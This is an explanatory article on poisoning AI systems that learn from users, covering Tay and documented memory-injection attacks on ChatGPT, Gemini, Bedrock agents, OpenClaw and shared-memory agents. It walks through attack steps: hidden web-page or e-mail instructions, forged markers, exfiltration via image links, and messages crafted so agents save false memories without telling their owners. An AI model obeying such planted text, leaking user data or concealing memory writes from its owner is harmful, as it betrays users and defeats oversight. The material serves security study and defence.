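# Poisoning of AI systems that learn from their users during deployment

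## How a deployed AI system learns from the people who use it

Some AI systems keep changing after release. Assistants such as ChatGPT save notes about their users and use them in later conversations. Companies also retrain their models on what users write and how they rate the answers. In a poisoning attack, an attacker supplies input that the system learns from, so that its later behaviour serves the attacker. The best-known early case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into abusive posts in 2016, although what Tay learned from them remains in dispute. A newer worry is that text hidden in a web page or e-mail can end up in an assistant's notes when the assistant reads the page or e-mail for its user.

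### Learning that ends with the conversation

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, computes its answers from its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set by training. The context is the text the model is given at that moment, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), a probability distribution over possible responses given the weights θ and the context c. If the model's design is fixed, past experience can change its later behaviour only by changing c or θ.

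Suppose a user says she is vegetarian and then asks for dinner ideas. Her sentence enters the model's context, so the answers leave out meat for the rest of the conversation. This is a kind of learning, but it lasts only for that conversation. The next one starts without her sentence, and the model's weights do not change. ChatGPT offers this as an option called temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A malicious sentence in such a chat can still do harm, but only while the chat lasts.

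Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, sort the ways a system can retain information by what persists. The context window lasts for one session, so anything more lasting has to be stored elsewhere. An external store carries text from one session to the next. A change to the weights remains in effect even when nobody supplies the original text again.

### Memory-based learning

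An assistant with memory keeps its weights fixed and saves text outside the model, to put back into the context later. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this in two steps. The first is the memory write, which happens during or after the present session:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory bank, the lasting store of entries about the user. The user submits U = (q, d), where q is the query she types and d is any other content she attaches or links, such as a document or web page. The memory writer W takes U and M and returns the entries to save, if any. The union ∪ adds those entries to M, giving the updated bank M'.

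The second step belongs to a later session:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

U' is the new input. R is the retrieval mechanism, which selects the entries in M' that seem relevant to U'. G is the language model, which generates the response y from the new input and the selected entries. Neither line changes the weights of G. The writer W receives all of U, which can include text that a stranger wrote, so that text can influence what the assistant saves about its user.

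For the vegetarian, W might save an entry such as "the user is vegetarian". Some weeks later, she asks for a week's meal plan without mentioning meat. R finds the entry, and G uses it along with her request to produce a vegetarian plan. Her preference is stored in her account as a line of text and affects only her. It can take effect in her next conversation, though OpenAI warns that memory updates can take time to propagate.

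In some assistants the model issues the command to save a memory, while in others a separate program, such as the memory manager Mem0, selects afterwards what to keep from the conversation. ChatGPT has come to save more without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original feature, released in April 2024, wrote entries only during a conversation and depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that composes a memory from many past chats without any such request. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 also updates entries as time passes, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. An entry may therefore record something the user never asked the assistant to save, and the wording may not be the user's.

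### Weight-based learning

Training on user data changes θ itself. In its simplest form, one training step on a batch of n examples is

θ' = θ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇_θ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, which falls as the model's behaviour on that example approaches what the trainer wants. The gradient ∇_θ ℓᵢ(θ) contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Dividing the sum by n averages the gradients over the batch, and the minus sign means the weights move opposite to this average. The learning rate η, a small positive number, sets the size of the move.

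When the data are ratings, the developer first turns each one into a reward rᵢ, for instance +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. A simple choice of loss is then

ℓᵢ(θ) = −rᵢ · log π_θ(yᵢ | Uᵢ)

where yᵢ is the response the model gave to input Uᵢ. A step that lowers this loss makes praised responses more probable and criticised ones less so. Working methods add refinements. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, scores each attempt against the average of its group and clips the loss to discourage large jumps. After many such steps the developer has a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the company can deploy or return to.

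Users' conversations can enter training in more than one way. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on conversations unless the user opts out, and if a user gives a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may be used for training even if she has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The company trains on chats if the user allows it. It stores rated conversations for up to five years and separates them from the user's ID before any use, which may include training.

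When a vegetarian gives a lentil recipe a thumbs up and her conversation enters a training batch, the training step slightly raises the probability of similar answers to similar requests. It creates no record that she is vegetarian. The model may become a little more reliable at respecting dietary limits if she stated hers in the conversation, or a little more likely to suggest lentils to people who eat meat if she didn't. The change is spread across the model's weights and reaches everyone who uses the new checkpoint once the company deploys it. The coding company Cursor can deploy a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

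One system can learn both by changing its weights and by storing text. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both with a single update rule, which takes the current weights, the current stored text and new experience, and returns new weights, new stored text or both. Stored text can also affect the weights. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on memories as well as chats if the user has left the relevant setting on, so a memory about one person could in principle contribute to the weights that serve everybody.

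Developers have reasons to want a system to learn both through text stored in its context and through changes to its weights. Stored text needs no training and can be used on the next task, but it takes up limited space. Weight changes take up no context space, but they are expensive, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, using 109 tasks in four environments. The model learned from its own attempts and the resulting feedback. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and also updating the weights with GRPO raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain came from the stored text, which helps explain why memory has become such a common feature.

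### Poisoning and indirect prompt injection

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage. By that definition, a false entry in an assistant's memory is not poisoning, because no training takes place. Pulipaka and colleagues nevertheless call it memory poisoning, as do Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. The broader usage seems right for systems that learn after release, because false memory entries and false training examples both shift the system's behaviour after the attacker has gone.

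*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which a model obeys instructions hidden in content it reads for a user, such as a web page or an e-mail. These attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a web page that is phrased as a command may function as one. Indirect prompt injection is distinct from poisoning, though the two often occur together.

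Hidden instructions and poisoning can each occur without the other. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant summarise one article wrongly, once, is not poisoning. A user who systematically praises false answers is attempting to poison the model without using a hidden instruction. The two combine when a hidden instruction causes a memory write. The attacker's text arrives inside d, the writer W saves a false entry m, and M' now contains m. In a later session, R(U', M') can return m to the model even if the input U' is harmless and the original web page no longer exists.

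Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attack could persist across sessions by copying the injection into memory. According to Dash and colleagues, memory poisoning needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it is to work. Xu and colleagues add that untrusted content must have a direct path to being written to persistent storage, or the injection does not outlast its session. Even after a successful write, the entry has no effect until retrieval selects it and the model acts on it.

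### Who the attackers are

An ordinary user can type anything, upload files and press the rating buttons. If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each account, false information that a user adds to memory misleads only that user, but if several people share a memory, it reaches the others too. A user can do more harm when the system trains on conversations, because the user's text and ratings then affect weights that everyone shares. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "training data control", and it requires control of only part of the dataset.

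A coordinated group of users can influence training more than a single user can, because each member has the same access. The training step averages over the examples in a batch, so each example in a batch of n has a weight of 1/n. If k of the examples come from the group and all push the model in the same direction, together they have a weight of k/n, while other users' varied preferences may partly cancel out. One person with many accounts can have the same effect.

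The third attacker is an outsider who never talks to the assistant and only writes content that it will read, such as a web page, a shared document, an e-mail or a file in a code repository. Pulipaka and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot access the weights, the developer's instructions or the memory bank, and is absent from the later session in which the false entry takes effect. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot pose as the user. Even with these limits, the attacker can reach the private memory of a stranger who has only opened a document. Influencing the weights is harder for an outsider. Anthropic, for example, leaves raw content from connected services such as Google Drive out of its training data, but may include text that a user copies directly into the conversation.

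A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can supply input that the system may learn from. For ChatGPT's memory, these can include past chats, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The rating buttons are part of the attack surface of the model's weights.

### What to ask of each route

How serious a weakness is depends on who can write to the system, whom the change reaches, how much input it takes, who can see it and how to undo it. The harmless example suggests that the two routes differ on most of these points. One sentence was enough to put the vegetarian's preference into the system's memory of her, where a person can read it as text. One rating in a large batch changes the weights very little, and that change is spread over so many numbers that nobody can find it by inspecting them.

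The last question, recoverability, is how completely, quickly and cheaply someone can undo the effects of poisoning. Xu and colleagues list reversibility and auditability among the strengths of external stores. This is true of the stored text but somewhat overstates how reversible and auditable the products are. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary does not include everything. To remove a saved fact, the user has to delete the memory, the chat in which they first mentioned it, and any other source that contains it, such as a file or a connected app. For the weights, the crude remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the bad data arrived, which also discards whatever the model has learned from everyone else since that checkpoint.

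## Tay in 2016 and the dispute over what it learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. It was available on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, and Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day Tay had posted so much racist and misogynistic abuse that Microsoft took it offline. The evidence that Tay learned the abuse is weaker than some textbooks suggest. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, for example, still says that users manipulated the chatbot's learning process.

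### Sixteen hours on Twitter

TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash* (2016) puts Tay's first tweet at 1:14 p.m. TechCabal is a Nigerian site, so this was probably Lagos time, or 8:14 a.m. in New York. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, used posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan to reconstruct the hours that followed on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 a.m. on 4chan's /pol/ board, whose members enjoy provoking public figures. For almost six hours they sent Tay abuse more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board. Thomas does not name the time zone, so his times are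 hard to compare with the launch time, but this does not affect the intervals between them.

Tay signed off just past midnight, after sixteen hours online. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that it had sent more than 96,000 tweets by then, or about 100 a minute. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that it had also gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, one of which called for genocide.

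Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident during testing on 30 March, Fortune (2016) reported. The bot got stuck in a loop and, several times a second, sent its more than 200,000 followers the same complaint about being rushed. This looks like an ordinary software fault rather than an attack.

### Microsoft's account

In a statement on 24 March, Microsoft connected the posts with learning, saying that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". DW's *A racist machine* quotes another early statement, which described a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". That phrase fits an echo function at least as well as it fits learning.

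Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the fullest account on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. The stated purpose of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is not quite the same as finding out what hostile users could do with it. Lee also said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and he admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not identify the vulnerability, and Microsoft has never published the mechanism.

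Lee also explained that Microsoft had expected better because of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had some 40 million users. XiaoIce's success had led the company to wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". BBC's *Tay* concluded that Western audiences react differently to a chatbot they can influence. This may be right, but the comparison is too loose to support it, because Lee did not say whether XiaoIce learned from its users in the same way, whether it had an echo command, or who reviewed its output. If XiaoIce lacked Tay's vulnerability, its good record is not evidence about how Chinese users behave.

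### What Tay was supposed to learn

Microsoft disclosed little about Tay's design. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that the bot drew on anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians. CNNMoney (2016) described it as essentially one central program, open to anyone, which picked up new language as people talked to it. On launch day, a Tay developer made a more modest claim, quoted in Walker (2016), that the more you talk to Tay, the smarter it gets "in terms of how she can speak to you". That sounds like personalisation, and if Tay did no other learning, a hostile user would mainly have spoiled their own conversations.

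The usual account, that users poisoned Tay, is true only if their messages changed its stored text or weights in a way that affected its replies to other people. If Tay merely repeated sentences on command and kept no trace of them, it did not learn from them.

### Echoes on command

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that nobody had taught Tay anything. A user gave the "repeat after me" command, Tay answered that it would do its best, the user typed something vile and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last message, making it look like Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. He published only a small sample, which he called non-random.

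Journalists noticed the same pattern but described it less strongly. The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying, while Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* attributed only some of them to it. Nobody published a count, and Microsoft's deletions made counting harder. Thomas had to recover one thread from Google's cache.

An echo function would explain why so many of the worst posts matched users' wording exactly. It would also explain why Lee described one specific vulnerability, and why, in Thomas's timeline, hours of random abuse achieved little until someone found the command. It does not explain Tay's offensive replies to users who had not told it what to say.

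PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay not only repeated phrases but also added them to its vocabulary. Thomas initially wrote that Tay could reuse dictated words in later conversations. He soon withdrew the claim because he had looked for dictated text that turned up again later and found none. This was the right test, but his search was quick and covered only the tweets he could still find, so it makes the claim doubtful without refuting it.

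### Rules left over from development

Such a command is odd in a chatbot made for casual conversation. Thomas thought it too blunt to have come from a conversational model. He guessed that engineers had written it as a rule for their own use during development and then forgotten to remove it, which would make the disaster a failure of quality control. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he proposed that the rule came from ALICE, a free chatbot that works from hand-written rules, each of which pairs a pattern in the user's message with a reply template.

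The match is poor. Thomas found a rule for "repeat after me" in a published copy of ALICE's rules, but the reply was a refusal to play word games. In the online version of ALICE that he tried, the same command produced only three dots. The rule that echoed text responded to a different command, "repeat this". He showed that older chatbots had rules of roughly this type, but not that Microsoft had used them. Thomas warned that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong, but Ottenheimer called the result scientific proof. The two men's accounts are also not independent, since Thomas had started from Ottenheimer's discovery.

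There is better evidence that Tay contained hand-written replies of some kind. After users tried persistently to win Tay over to Gamergate, an online campaign notorious for harassing women in the games industry, Tay began to answer questions about it with one of a couple of almost identical sentences condemning it. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that staff had intervened, while Thomas thought it was a rule against trolls. Either way, somebody at Microsoft probably wrote the replies.

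Rules can explain the echo command and the stock answers, but they are a weaker explanation for the strange, apparently improvised sentences that Tay also produced. Thomas himself assumed that those came from a language-generating system. An anonymous commenter under his post, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI in it, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Offensive replies that nobody dictated

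The argument that Tay learned from users rests on tweets that did not simply repeat a user's words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's reply linked him to Hitler. New America recounts that Tay denied the Holocaust had happened when asked about it directly. The Verge found that within fifteen hours Tay had both condemned and praised feminism, and had sent both admiring and demeaning replies about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, without being told to repeat either remark about her. An IEEE Spectrum article in the AI Incident Database uses the Gervais reply as an example of Tay internalising the trolls' language and repeating it unprompted.

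If nobody dictated these replies, echoing cannot be the whole explanation. But the abuse of 23 March may not have caused them either. Thomas read the Gervais reply as a sentence pattern with the wrong associations filled in. He suggested that Tay might have produced the same sentence with Jesus in place of Hitler if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian. Such associations could have come from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch. Tay's contradictory replies about feminism also count against the view that users changed its weights a lot. A large change should have made the replies lean in one direction, though a small one would be compatible with a mixture.

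If someone had asked Tay the same neutral questions from fresh accounts in the morning and again at midnight, and the answers had become much worse, learning from users would be a likely explanation. It would be even stronger evidence if a distinctive phrase from one user had later appeared in a stranger's conversation.

Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after its launch. The developer traced the change through the logs to a single vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and months later it had improved but still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but it includes a trail from one user's input to the bot's later output, which the public record on Tay lacks.

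### The entry in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and treats the learning as fact. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, classes it as a real incident rather than a research exercise and names 4chan users as the attackers. It divides the attack into four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages.
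2. They exploited Tay's use of its conversations as training data.
3. They used the "repeat after me" function to skew that data towards abusive language. MITRE files this under persistence, its heading for ways of keeping a foothold in a system.
4. Tay began to produce abuse unprompted, in conversations with innocent users.

The third step is the disputed one. MITRE classifies it as *Poison Training Data*, which it defines as modifying a model's data or labels, so the classification depends on echoed text having entered Tay's training data. That is essentially the claim Thomas withdrew. MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, and if this means that Microsoft supplied or approved MITRE's account, the account is more credible. But the only Microsoft document MITRE cites is Lee's post, which doesn't describe echoed text entering the training data. The US standards institute's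 narrower definition of poisoning would also cover Tay only if users' messages entered its training.

### Responsibility for software that learns

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) treats Tay as a symptom of a wider problem with learning software, meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Conventional software stops changing at release, so someone who understands the code can usually trace an error. Learning software keeps changing, and its developers cannot be confident how it will behave. The paper concludes that such software always has a vulnerability like Tay's, that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", and that developers who expose it to the public take on an extra burden of care.

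At a minimum, they wanted people to monitor Tay closely during its first day. They argued that the public would then have seen none of the abuse and the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. This would work only if staff checked posts before they appeared, which at 100 tweets a minute would require a large team or a much slower bot. The AI specialist Azeem Azhar was willing to accept slower replies, and suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days or blocking a list of terms (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*).

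If Thomas is right, the remedy is different, because testers can find a forgotten command and remove it before release. Tay would then be a weak example of what Miller and colleagues argue, but their argument does not depend on Tay, and they had been making a version of it since 2008. Removing one command would not protect a chatbot that did learn from the public, as Meta intended BlenderBot 3 to do in 2022.

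### What the attackers needed

Tay was easy to attack. Anyone with a Twitter account could write to the bot, and anyone could read the instructions on 4chan, which required no registration. One user's discovery became a method for many users within five minutes, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of launching it. The attack also harmed people who had not taken part in the conversations. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot of Tay tweeting an insult at Quinn after another user had prompted it.

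These facts are true whether Tay was echoing, following old rules or learning. They matter for any system that takes input from the public, and more so if it retains that input. They are not evidence that anyone poisoned Tay's weights, or that Tay stored the abuse and reused it later. Settling that would require comparing the system before and after the attack, which only Microsoft could do.

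## How attackers reach an assistant's memory

If an assistant saves notes, a researcher can plant a sentence and then check whether it appears in the list of saved memories. Outsiders could not inspect what Tay kept. Security researchers have planted memories in several commercial products since 2024. These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but each is usually a single success on the researcher's own account, so estimates of how often attacks succeed come from laboratory experiments. The best evidence that anyone plants memories for gain is a report that Microsoft published in February 2026.

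### Documents and web pages

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. The attacker controls only the text of the page, and the victim has to ask ChatGPT to read it. Instructions in the text then cause ChatGPT to call the tool it uses to save memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

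In June, Rehberger returned with a more damaging version, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the saved entry was a standing instruction to send the user's conversations to the attacker. It made ChatGPT add an image from the attacker's server to its answers, with the user's words in the image's web address. When the app fetched the image, which could be invisible, it sent those words to the attacker. Because ChatGPT put the entry into the context of every new chat, the leak continued in conversations unrelated to the original page.

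OpenAI had known since April 2023 that attackers could use images to leak data from ChatGPT. It partly blocked the method in the web version that December, but the macOS app shipped with the same vulnerability. OpenAI's fix in September 2024 stopped the leak, though Embrace The Red stated that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory its author wanted.

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a later attack on ChatGPT, followed the same pattern with a shared file. When the victim gives ChatGPT the file, ChatGPT saves the attacker's instructions from it to memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question. In Radware's demonstration, the task was again to leak data.

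As a safeguard against this kind of attack, Google's Gemini generally does not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it is processing untrusted content. In February 2025 Rehberger published a way around this in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. His document made Gemini write an instruction into its summary to save some false facts if the user gave a certain short reply, and then end with a question that invited one. When the user replied, Gemini saved the facts as if the user had requested it. Dash and colleagues call this conditional command insertion. The trigger words included both "yes" and "no", so declining would not have prevented the save. When asked afterwards for the user's age, Gemini gave the false one from the document.

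This attack requires more of the victim, who must upload the document and then continue the conversation. Gemini also displays a notice when it saves something, with a link to the saved entries. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, though it did not rule out a fix by the product team. The likelihood rating is defensible, but the impact rating is harder to accept because a false entry that the user overlooks can affect any later answer.

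Google had already dealt with an earlier attack that used the same delay. According to Techzine, it restricted the links that Gemini could display and took no further steps once there was no known way to get data out. OpenAI's 2024 fix also only stopped attackers from getting data out. Neither fix helps a user whose assistant has saved a false fact and now gives worse advice.

Some agents save without calling a memory tool at all. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to build their own agents, a language model can summarise each session when it ends, and later sessions receive the summary as part of the agent's instructions. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on that summary. The researchers built a travel chatbot with Amazon's default settings for summaries and a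 separate memory for each user. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker persuades the victim to give the chatbot a link. The page lists national parks and their nearest airports, with invisible instructions underneath.
2. The chatbot fetches the page and answers the victim's question normally. The hidden instructions concern the later summary, so nothing odd appears on screen.
3. The session ends, and the summarising model receives the whole conversation, including the text of the page. Forged markers in that text appear to close the conversation, so the model handles the lines after them as instructions from the developer and copies them into the summary.
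4. In a later session, the chatbot follows the saved instructions and uses its own web tool to send the conversation history to the attacker's server.

Bedrock can keep such summaries for up to 365 days. Amazon welcomed the research but told Unit 42 that the problem was easy to mitigate with Guardrails, its optional filter for prompt attacks. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so their result doesn't test that claim. They agreed that the problem came from how language models handle untrusted text, not from Bedrock itself. They used the real platform but ran the attack on their own chatbot, which had no customers.

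Researchers kept finding variants in 2026. In July, *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) reported a demonstration called GhostWriter. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent uses weeks later in unrelated tasks. A threat model describes what an attacker could do, so this one is not evidence of an actual attack.

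### Links that pre-fill a prompt

Most major assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so a link can open the assistant with a request already typed in. Some companies' websites use such links for buttons that offer to summarise an article. In an attack, the link also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and the victim only has to click the button.

A hidden instruction in a document arrives as attached content (d in the earlier notation), whereas a pre-filled prompt takes the place of the user's own query (q). A safeguard that blocks instructions in attached content but allows those in the user's query would therefore let a pre-filled prompt through.

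Microsoft named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the report's introduction). They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples ask the assistant to treat the company as an authority or a source to cite. The most aggressive put entire advertisements into memory. A free software package called CiteMET supplies the buttons, so companies did not need to work out the technique themselves. Tools of this kind are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

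These are counts of attempts. Microsoft gives security teams a search query for finding users who clicked such links, but it does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. The report opens with a hypothetical story in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice, although Microsoft goes on to write, "This isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier. It says its assistant Copilot filters known attack patterns and separates users' instructions from outside content.

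The count could understate how common the practice is, since it comes from links in e-mail and may miss buttons that appear only on websites. It is good evidence that ordinary companies think planting memories is worth trying, but it is unknown whether doing so brings them any customers.

Security organisations now have separate categories for these attacks. Microsoft classifies the practice as "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory" in ATLAS, a MITRE catalogue that lists Tay under a separate category for poisoned training data. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, added "Memory & Context Poisoning" to its top ten for AI agents in December 2025, according to Automation Switch.

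### E-mail

An attacker who uses e-mail needs only the victim's address, and the victim may not have to do anything. Personal agents such as the open-source program OpenClaw keep notes in files and can read their owner's mail. The agent sometimes reads the inbox because the owner asks for a summary, and at other times checks it on a schedule and reports only if something seems urgent.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what a single message can do to such agents. The attacker cannot see how the agent reacts and cannot try again. An attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false entry, does not reveal the attack in its visible reply, and answers a related question differently in a new session because of the entry.

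The researchers trained a small language model to write the messages and called the system MemGhost. During training, the model practised on a local imitation of a personal agent, and another model scored each message on what the imitation saved and what it disclosed. The overall score was roughly the product of the two, so a message that led to no memory write scored zero. The team used 52 false memories for training and kept 56 others for the test. The table gives the share of those 56 for which all three conditions held.

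| Agent and model | Scheduled check | Owner asks for the inbox | Owner also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude-based agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude-based agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The injection rate, the share of attempts in which the agent saves the false entry, was higher still, at 96.4% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw in scheduled checks. The training made a large difference, since cruder messages that told the agent to save something and keep quiet about it never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. It was hardly necessary against Grok 4.1 Fast, a weaker target, on which the simplest of these messages achieved full success in 78.6% of scheduled checks.

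In the runs behind the last column, the owner also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, this cut full success from 75.0% to 1.8%, mainly because the agent disclosed what had happened. It still saved the false entry in 67.9% of runs, so the owner would then have to notice the disclosure and delete the entry. During a scheduled check, the owner is not there to request a report.

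These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false entry, placed directly in memory, changed the behaviour of GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. The test therefore excluded false memories that this agent would have ignored. Each run also began with the message already in the inbox, past any spam filter. The researchers correctly reply that filters which verify a sender cannot stop mail from a hijacked account or a domain the attacker legitimately owns, but this does not show how many of their messages would have reached the inbox.

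All of these tests took place in isolated containers with invented users, although some of the agent software is the same as people run at home. The team planned to inform the developers before publication, but the paper doesn't include a response from them.

E-mail may be even more effective against agents that save everything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) considers an office assistant that saves each interaction it processes to memory, as a summary, as extracted facts or word for word. An attacker's e-mail would not need to include an instruction to save its contents.

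### Connected tools and other agents

Agents also read text from the tools they use. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack by an employee on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. The employee registers a malicious tool server in a gateway that finance teams use, giving it a name that suggests the sales software Salesforce. Every agent connected to the gateway finds the tool automatically, and hidden instructions in the tool's description make the agents call it during ordinary use. The employee uses the tool to poison the agents' memory and so keeps control of them after losing access.

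An attacker who controls one agent may not need hidden instructions to reach the memory of others. Unit 42 found that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, automatically created permissions that let any agent in an account write to the memory of every other agent in that account. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AWS replied that the permissions worked as designed but were unfit for production. A company can avoid this problem by setting narrower permissions, but no comparable fix is known for hidden instructions.

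### Memory that several users share

If an agent keeps one memory for all its users, an attacker can reach that memory as an ordinary user. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this attack MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The agents they study save each question with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve the most similar past records as examples when a new question comes in.

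Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's records whenever someone asks about patient A. She asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why A's data is now in B's file. The agent repeats the explanation at the start of its reasoning, looks up B and saves the exchange to memory. She then asks more questions about A, shortening the explanation each time. The agent retrieves the earlier exchanges as examples and continues to look up B. By the end, the saved question looks innocent, but the reasoning stored with it still leads to B. When a nurse later asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve that exchange because the two questions are so similar.

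Across three agents and four datasets, the injection rate averaged 98.2%. The attack success rate, the share of victims' questions for which the agent followed the false reasoning, averaged 76.8%. It ranged from 57.0% for patient records in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. These were research agents and had no vendor to respond.

The attack depends on memory shared between users, which Dong and colleagues consider common. As one example, they wrongly cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as a way for users to share saved memories. That setting concerns training and does not put one person's entries into another person's chats. They point out that if an agent keeps a separate memory for each user, an attacker could still hijack the victim's account.

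In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent with and without legitimate records in its memory. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate records in place, two of them about the victim, success fell to about 6% for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama. The agent retrieved only three records per question in these runs. When it retrieved ten, success rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama, because more poisoned records were retrieved alongside the legitimate ones.

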